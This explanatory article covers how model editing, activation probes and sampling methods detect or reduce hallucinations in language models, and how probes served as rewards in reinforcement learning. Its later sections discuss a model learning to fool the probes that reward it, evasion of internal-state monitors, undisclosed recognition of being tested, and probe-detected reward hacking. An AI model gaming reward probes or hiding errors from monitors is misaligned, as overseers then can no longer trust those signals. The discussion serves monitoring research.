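Hallucination, treated as a trait, is a general readiness to make things up. Steering a model against it could plausibly make the model answer "I don't know" more often. It would not supply missing facts, such as which ocean the Java Trench is in, so the separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions matter here too.

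### Editing a single fact

Editing changes the weights themselves, and unlike a general steering vector it can insert a particular fact. *Rank-one model editing* (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing, changes the W_down matrix of one feed-forward layer. It treats the layer as a memory that looks up facts by a key. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the layer's output Wk is what the memory returns. To make it return a new vector v instead, a simplified version of the method computes

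W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The fraction multiplies one column of numbers by one row, which is why mathematicians call the change "rank one".

Suppose a toy layer has two neurons and two outputs, where the first output supports "Pacific" and the second supports "Indian". Its weight matrix W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and "Java Trench" produces the activations k = (1, 2). The layer returns (3, 0), which supports "Pacific". To make it return (0, 3), the edit has to add (−3, 3) to the output for k. Multiplying (−3, 3) by kᵀ and dividing by kᵀk = 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 gives a change to W with the rows (−0.6, −1.2) and (0.6, 1.2). After this change, the model favours "Indian".

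The edit also affects other names, to the extent that their activations overlap with the key. A name with activations (2, −1) has no overlap, so its output stays the same. If "Mariana Trench" produces (1, 1), the edit adds 3/5 of the full change, or (−1.8, 1.8). Its output goes from (2, 0) to (0.2, 1.8), so the model wrongly places the Mariana Trench in the Indian Ocean.

The full method reduces such damage by using statistics on how activations vary in a large collection of text, but researchers still have to check for it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) scored edits on whether the new answer replaced the old one, whether it also appeared when they reworded the prompt, and whether answers about similar subjects stayed the same. For instance, an edit about Paris should not change the model's answers about Marseille.

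### Tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit partly from their causal tracing results. Hase and colleagues tested whether this choice makes sense for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly through the network, then used ROME at various layers to replace each true answer with a false one. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where its tracing effect is strongest.

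Edits did not work better for facts with a stronger tracing effect at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, they worked slightly worse for such facts (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits in layers 4 to 9 worked even for the many facts that tracing placed elsewhere, such as in layers 16 to 20.

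Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely. They added noise to the subject's name and edited the model to give the correct answer anyway. Tracing results were now somewhat related to editing success, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to pick the layer.

Editing one layer can probably change a model's answer even when the fact is stored in another, because every layer adds to the same sum. If a later layer adds 3 points to "Pacific", an edit that makes an earlier layer add 5 points to "Indian" can outweigh that contribution without removing it. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that researchers have found where the model stores the fact. Similarly, a steering vector that changes a model's answers isn't necessarily the signal the model normally uses.

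### Side effects and repeated edits

Editing a model can change one answer without changing the others that follow from it. Niu and colleagues found that a model edited to give a new capital for Ireland may not answer "Ireland" when asked which country that city is the capital of. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which some editing methods also made models less robust in general.

A later edit can undo an earlier one. In the toy layer, a second edit could restore the output for "Mariana Trench" to (2, 0). Because the two names overlap, it would also add (2.7, −2.7) to the output for "Java Trench", which would become (2.7, 0.3). The model would then answer "Pacific" to both questions, as it did before the first edit. Calculating a single change that gives the right answer to both questions would avoid this conflict, but it would protect only the facts the developer includes. Real layers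 have thousands of neurons, so most names should overlap less, but thousands of edits could still add up to a large change in the layer's outputs.

Another option is to fine-tune a model on documents that assert a new fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, found that this sometimes makes the model treat the fact as true rather than just repeat it.

Removing knowledge is also difficult. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A corrected falsehood could persist in a similar way and return under a prompt that the developer didn't test.

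### Which errors steering could correct

If a model never learned which ocean contains the Java Trench, steering it along a general truth direction cannot supply the answer. At best, steering can make the model decline. To answer correctly, the model needs the fact from outside, for example from a web search or from a developer who knows it and edits it in.

Steering is more likely to correct an error when the model knows the fact but fails to retrieve it. *HACK* (2025) uses this difference to check its classification of errors. Steering should be able to correct errors on facts the model knows, but not errors on facts it doesn't, so a difference between the two groups supports the classification. The gain may be modest, though, as it was when Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to choose among a model's own answers.

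Steering could also help when a user's mistaken opinion changes the answer a model would otherwise give, as Chen and colleagues' ablations in Llama suggest. But a model also has to accept correct objections. If it wrongly answers "Pacific" and the user correctly replies that the trench is in the Indian Ocean, steering it against agreement would preserve the error.

Misleading documents pose the same problem, because whether a model should rely on its memory or the document depends on the question. In an example from Huang, a passage names the previous holder of an office, which is the right answer only if the user asks what the passage states. Researchers can find directions that shift a model towards its memory or towards the document, but neither direction indicates which source is right.

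A model that misleads deliberately also has the true answer, so steering could in principle make it give that answer. Researchers would need examples of such deception to find a direction to steer along. Ying and colleagues warn that a direction fitted to known kinds of deception may miss new kinds.

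## Using internal signals to flag errors and to train

Steering and editing change what a model writes, but developers can also use its activations, without changing them, to predict whether an answer will be wrong. An application can then warn the user, search for the answer or have the model abstain. Researchers have also used these predictions as rewards in training. That could make the model err less, but it could also teach the model to get better scores without becoming more truthful.

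### When to read the activations

A detector runs a probe on the model's activations at chosen layers and tokens to estimate the probability of an error, and the application acts if that probability is above a threshold.

If an application reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, it can still run a search before the user sees a wrong answer. Activations at the answer tokens also reflect the answer itself, but an application that waits for them may have to withdraw text that is already on the screen.

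A detector that uses only the activations at the end of the prompt can't distinguish a model's right answers to a question from its wrong ones. Suppose a model picks its words at random and answers the Java Trench question with the Indian Ocean half the time and the Pacific the other half. The activations are identical every time, so both answers get the same score. That score can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong.

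### Predicting errors before the first word

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tested early detection on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They scored every feed-forward neuron by how differently it behaves before false and true answers:

R = |δ_false − δ_true| × ‖d‖

Here d is the neuron's output vector, and δ is the neuron's activation minus the gate value that goes into the curve σ, averaged over questions the model answered falsely or truthfully. The researchers subtract the gate value because this worked best overall among the three options they tried.

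The toy neuron from the first section has a gate value of 2 for both (1, 2) and (1, 3), and activations of 1.76 and 3.52, so δ is −0.24 and 1.52. If these were the neuron's average δ values before true and false answers, the difference between them would be 1.76. Multiplying that by the length of the output vector, about 1.12, gives a score of about 1.97.

The researchers ranked the neurons on 8,000 prompts about simple facts and kept as many of the top neurons as the residual stream has entries (3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B). They then trained classifiers to detect hallucinations from these neurons on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested them on 10,000 others. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched no reference answer and a judge model also marked it false, and they excluded refusals. The table compares the AUROC of these classifiers, classifiers trained on the final layer's residual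 stream, and two methods that use only the model's output.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network on selected neurons | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Small neural network on residual stream | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.820 |
| Linear probe on selected neurons | 0.802 | 0.742 | 0.768 |
| Linear probe on residual stream | 0.762 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.730 | 0.745 | 0.720 |
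| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.625 | 0.749 | 0.763 |

The type of classifier mattered more than its input. Replacing a linear probe with a small network raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.12, while switching the network's input between neurons and the residual stream changed it by less than 0.02. For Qwen, the lowest token score, which requires no probe, did slightly better than either linear probe.

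Early detection also lost little accuracy. Mistral's 0.843 is close to the 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues reached on trivia by reading the answer tokens, though they used a simpler linear probe.

Choosing the neurons carefully made little difference at this size. On the prompts used for ranking, equally large random sets did slightly better than the selected ones, much as Vankadaru and colleagues had found for medical questions. Selection helped most when the classifier could use only a few neurons. A linear probe using 16 selected neurons did better on TriviaQA than one using the whole final residual stream.

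Using such small sets of neurons probably saves very little time or memory, though Derogar Odolou and colleagues did not measure this. A linear probe on 3,584 numbers needs 3,584 multiplications, while a model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 7 billion for each token. Cutting the probe to 16 neurons removes less than a millionth of the total. The practical advantage of their method over the original H-neuron method is that it does not need another language model to locate the answer tokens.

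### Sampling several answers instead

A detector can also do without activations by asking the model the same question several times. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used to detect hallucinations in a *Nature* paper, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group. Suppose a model names the Indian Ocean six times, the Pacific three times and the Atlantic once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 1.3 bits. Grouping by meaning matters because "the Indian Ocean" and "It's in the Indian Ocean" would otherwise count as disagreement. If all ten answers are the same, the entropy is 0, even if all ten are "Pacific". The method therefore misses errors that a model repeats consistently, which Orgad and colleagues' probes also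 found hard to predict.

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, plus the computation needed to compare them. A probe adds almost no computation to a single answer, but it requires access to the model's activations and labelled examples for training.

Neither the NeuroActiSep study nor the study of a related method, MHAD, directly compares its method with semantic entropy. *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* (Luan Zhang, Dandan Song and colleagues, 2025) does compare MHAD with SelfCheckGPT, which, like semantic entropy, checks whether several sampled answers agree.

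MHAD uses activations from when the model starts and finishes its answer. Its "neurons" are single entries in the output vectors of attention, feed-forward parts or whole layers, whereas this article uses the word for hidden units. Its developers train a probe on each layer and keep the entries with the largest weights, adding entries until their squared weights reach a set share of the total. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, their squares are 9, 4 and 1, so the first two entries account for 93% of the total. A small network then takes the selected entries from the best layers as input.

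On 500 general-knowledge questions and five models with 7 to 13 billion weights, MHAD had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for SelfCheckGPT. This advantage is partly due to MHAD's training on 2,000 questions from the same collection, whereas SelfCheckGPT needs no training. The researchers also counted every response without the reference answer as a hallucination, so MHAD may partly be detecting refusals. A network that read the attention output of a single layer at the end of the answer scored 0.71 to 0.77, so selecting entries and layers was not the main source of MHAD's accuracy.

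MHAD did much worse when the prompt contained misleading information about the question. The share of wrong answers rose by 17 to 28 percentage points, and the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.66. For Llama 3 8B, every version of MHAD was worse than guessing, possibly because a model is more confident when it copies a false passage than when it resists one. A detector that treats uncertainty as a sign of error would then rank wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones. Luan Zhang and colleagues call the method robust because detectors based on output probabilities scored even lower, at 0.37 to 0.47.

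### Why most alarms can be false

AUROC compares one wrong answer with one right answer at a time, so it doesn't depend on how common errors are. The usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a detector catches 78% of errors and clears 78% of correct answers, about as accurate as the H-neuron classifiers were on trivia. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong, 1,000 answers divide up as follows:

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
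|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 78 | 198 | 276 |
| Cleared | 22 | 702 | 724 |

Only 78 of the 276 alarms, or about 28%, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 78% of the alarms would be correct. The share falls as models improve. If only 2% of answers were wrong, about 7% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The cleared answers are still more reliable than before, because only 3% of them are wrong. The detector's usefulness therefore depends on how the application responds to an alarm. A warning on every flagged answer would mostly cast doubt on correct answers, and users might learn to ignore it. Having the model abstain whenever an answer is flagged would remove 78 errors and 198 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

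A false alarm does less harm if the model responds by searching. Suppose that searching gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the model's own answer would have been right. Searching for all 1,000 questions would give 900 correct answers, the same number as with no searching. Searching only for the 276 flagged questions would give about 950, because most of the model's correct answers would stay unchanged.

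Raising the threshold for flagging an answer makes a detector's alarms more trustworthy, but the detector then misses more errors. Changing the threshold can't fix a detector that ranks answers badly, which can happen whenever users ask different kinds of questions from those in the training data.

### Flagging claims in a long answer

A warning about a whole answer is little use if the answer makes 60 claims. In the sentence "The Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean and is 9,500 metres deep", only the depth is wrong. Obeso and colleagues (2025) developed probes that flag invented names and details in long answers. They also created LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

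In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used these questions to build a detector for Gemma-3-12B-IT. They use "features" to mean whatever a probe can read from activations, not the units of a sparse autoencoder. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, pick out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and use web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated.

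They then trained two probes to reproduce these labels from Gemma's activations. The first predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the previous token. The second uses the activations across a whole claim to estimate the probability that the claim is false. On new answers, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94.

That figure relied on Gemini to mark where each claim began and ended. In another test, the probes both located and judged claims while the model was writing, with the threshold for flagging set at an estimated probability of 0.7. 85% of the claims they flagged were false, but they caught only 56% of all false claims.

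The detector's precision would be lower for a more accurate model. If 30% of claims in this test were false, the reported figures would mean that the detector wrongly flags about 4% of true claims. If it kept the same error rates on text in which only 10% of claims were false, about 60% of its alarms would be right.

### Turning a probe into a reward

Prasad and colleagues also used probes to train Gemma by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the attempts with the highest rewards more likely. Having Gemini check every attempt with a web search would be expensive, so a probe supplied the main part of the reward:

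1. Gemma writes a long answer, and the detector flags a claim in it.
2. In a separate context, Gemma chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable response.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the response. A probe reads the copy's activations and estimates whether the response deals with the error properly. Retractions and corrections have separate probes, both trained to imitate Gemini's grades.
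4. The original Gemma also grades the response in words, for legibility and for staying on topic. The reward is the product of these grades and the probe's score, so an unreadable response earns little even if the probe rates it highly.

A retraction is easier to produce than a correction because it only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, while a correction also has to supply the truth. Gemma could therefore have learned to retract everything for the reward. To prevent this, the researchers kept adjusting the rewards to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

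The researchers spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000, or about 90 times as much. The probes still needed Gemini's labels to begin with.

### What the 58% reduction consists of

The complete system, which ran the trained model together with the detector, reduced hallucinated claims by 58%. For each claim the detector flagged, the model wrote 32 responses, and the system used the probes to choose among them.

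Out of every 100 false claims by the original model, training alone eliminated 10. The system's corrections and retractions resolved a net 13 more. Inserting them into the answer as the model wrote it prevented another 35, because the model made fewer false claims afterwards.

Much of this benefit doesn't require the new training. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same detector and its own responses inserted into the text. Plausibly, as the researchers also suggest, having its errors pointed out makes the model more cautious for the rest of the answer.

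The detector still missed 44 of every 100 false claims the trained system generated. Of the other 56, the model properly corrected about 12, properly retracted about 20, and failed to deal with about 24. More than half of its successes were therefore retractions, which removed a false claim without supplying a true one.

The researchers checked whether Gemma had simply become vaguer. Without inserted responses, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Inserting responses reduced this to 59.1, so making fewer claims explains a little of the gain from inserting them. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

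Scores on ten standard tests changed little, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%. But these tests may not have detected some damage. The original model scored only 23.3% on the mathematics test MATH in this set-up, compared with 83.8% in Google's report, so the set-up probably measured its mathematical ability poorly.

Gemini's role is a larger concern because it both provided the training labels and measured the final improvement. If it labels a certain kind of false claim as true, Gemma could learn to make more of those claims and appear more truthful. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of labels agree partly by design, and they checked samples by hand.

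### Can a model learn to fool the probe?

A probe measures truth imperfectly, and training pushes a model towards whatever earns the reward. The linear truth probe from the earlier example scores an activation vector (a, b) as 2a − b and classifies anything above 2.5 as true. A false statement with the vector (1, 2) scores 0. If training raised the first number to 2.5, the same statement, with its wording unchanged, would score 3 and be classified as true.

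This risk is real for detectors that read the model being trained. Bailey and colleagues (2024) found that altered activations can get past defences that monitor a model's internal state. Goodfire's detector instead reads a frozen copy of the original model, which blocks the most direct way for the model to evade detection. Training can change Gemma's own activations, but it can affect the copy's activations only through the text Gemma writes.

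The model could still learn to write text that misleads the copy. A confident tone or a precise-looking date might raise the probe's score if these were more common in the good corrections the probe was trained on. Requiring the text to be legible and relevant limits how the model can do this but doesn't prevent it.

The results so far suggest that Gemma mostly learned the intended behaviour. Gemini's checks, which used web search and did not depend on the probes, found more successful corrections and retractions as training went on. When used to choose among responses, the reward probes also worked about equally well on the trained model's activations and the original's. If Gemma had learned to disguise errors internally, the probes should have done worse on the trained model's activations.

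However, training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that further optimisation could change the outcome. They trained Gemma on the reward probes but not on the probes that flag false claims, which partly protects the detector. If a developer used the same probe to reward the model and to flag false claims, a fall in alarms could mean either that the model was making fewer errors or that the probe was missing more of them. The developer would need separate fact-checks to tell which.

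### Internal monitoring in practice

Anthropic already uses internal signals in production, mainly to look for misbehaviour. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a shift from trying to explain neural networks completely towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

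According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

One such tool is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model appeared to recognise it was being tested but didn't say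 so.

Descriptions are more flexible than a probe, which detects only the property it was trained for. But training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description may itself contain a plausible falsehood. Anthropic's researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Others have made similar choices. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes detected cases of cheating on coding tasks that monitors of written reasoning had missed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more guarded. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood.

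### Retrieval and abstention training

Developers can also reduce false answers without understanding a model's internal workings. One way is *retrieval*, which means searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. Unlike a probe, retrieval can supply a fact the model never learned and give the user a source to check.

Retrieval depends on the quality of the documents, though. In the test with misleading information, Llama 3 8B's share of wrong answers rose from about 37% to 65%. Luan Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was especially vulnerable because it follows instructions well. MHAD couldn't detect these errors, so detectors that use internal signals may miss errors caused by misleading retrieved text.

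Abstention training teaches a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Developers can choose the training examples by checking the model's answers, without looking at its activations. Cheang and colleagues found that this training works less well on errors that come from a strong, misleading association, and probes often miss those errors too.

These methods and the probe-based ones were tested on different models and questions, so the published results don't show which reduces errors most. A fair test would give each method the same questions and resources. It would also include detectors based on output probabilities, which sometimes detect errors as well as a probe does and require almost no extra computation.

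Goodfire's system already combines retrieval with probes. Gemini searched the web for evidence about which claims were true, and the probes learned from the labels it produced. The probes need little enough compute to be used throughout the language model's training.
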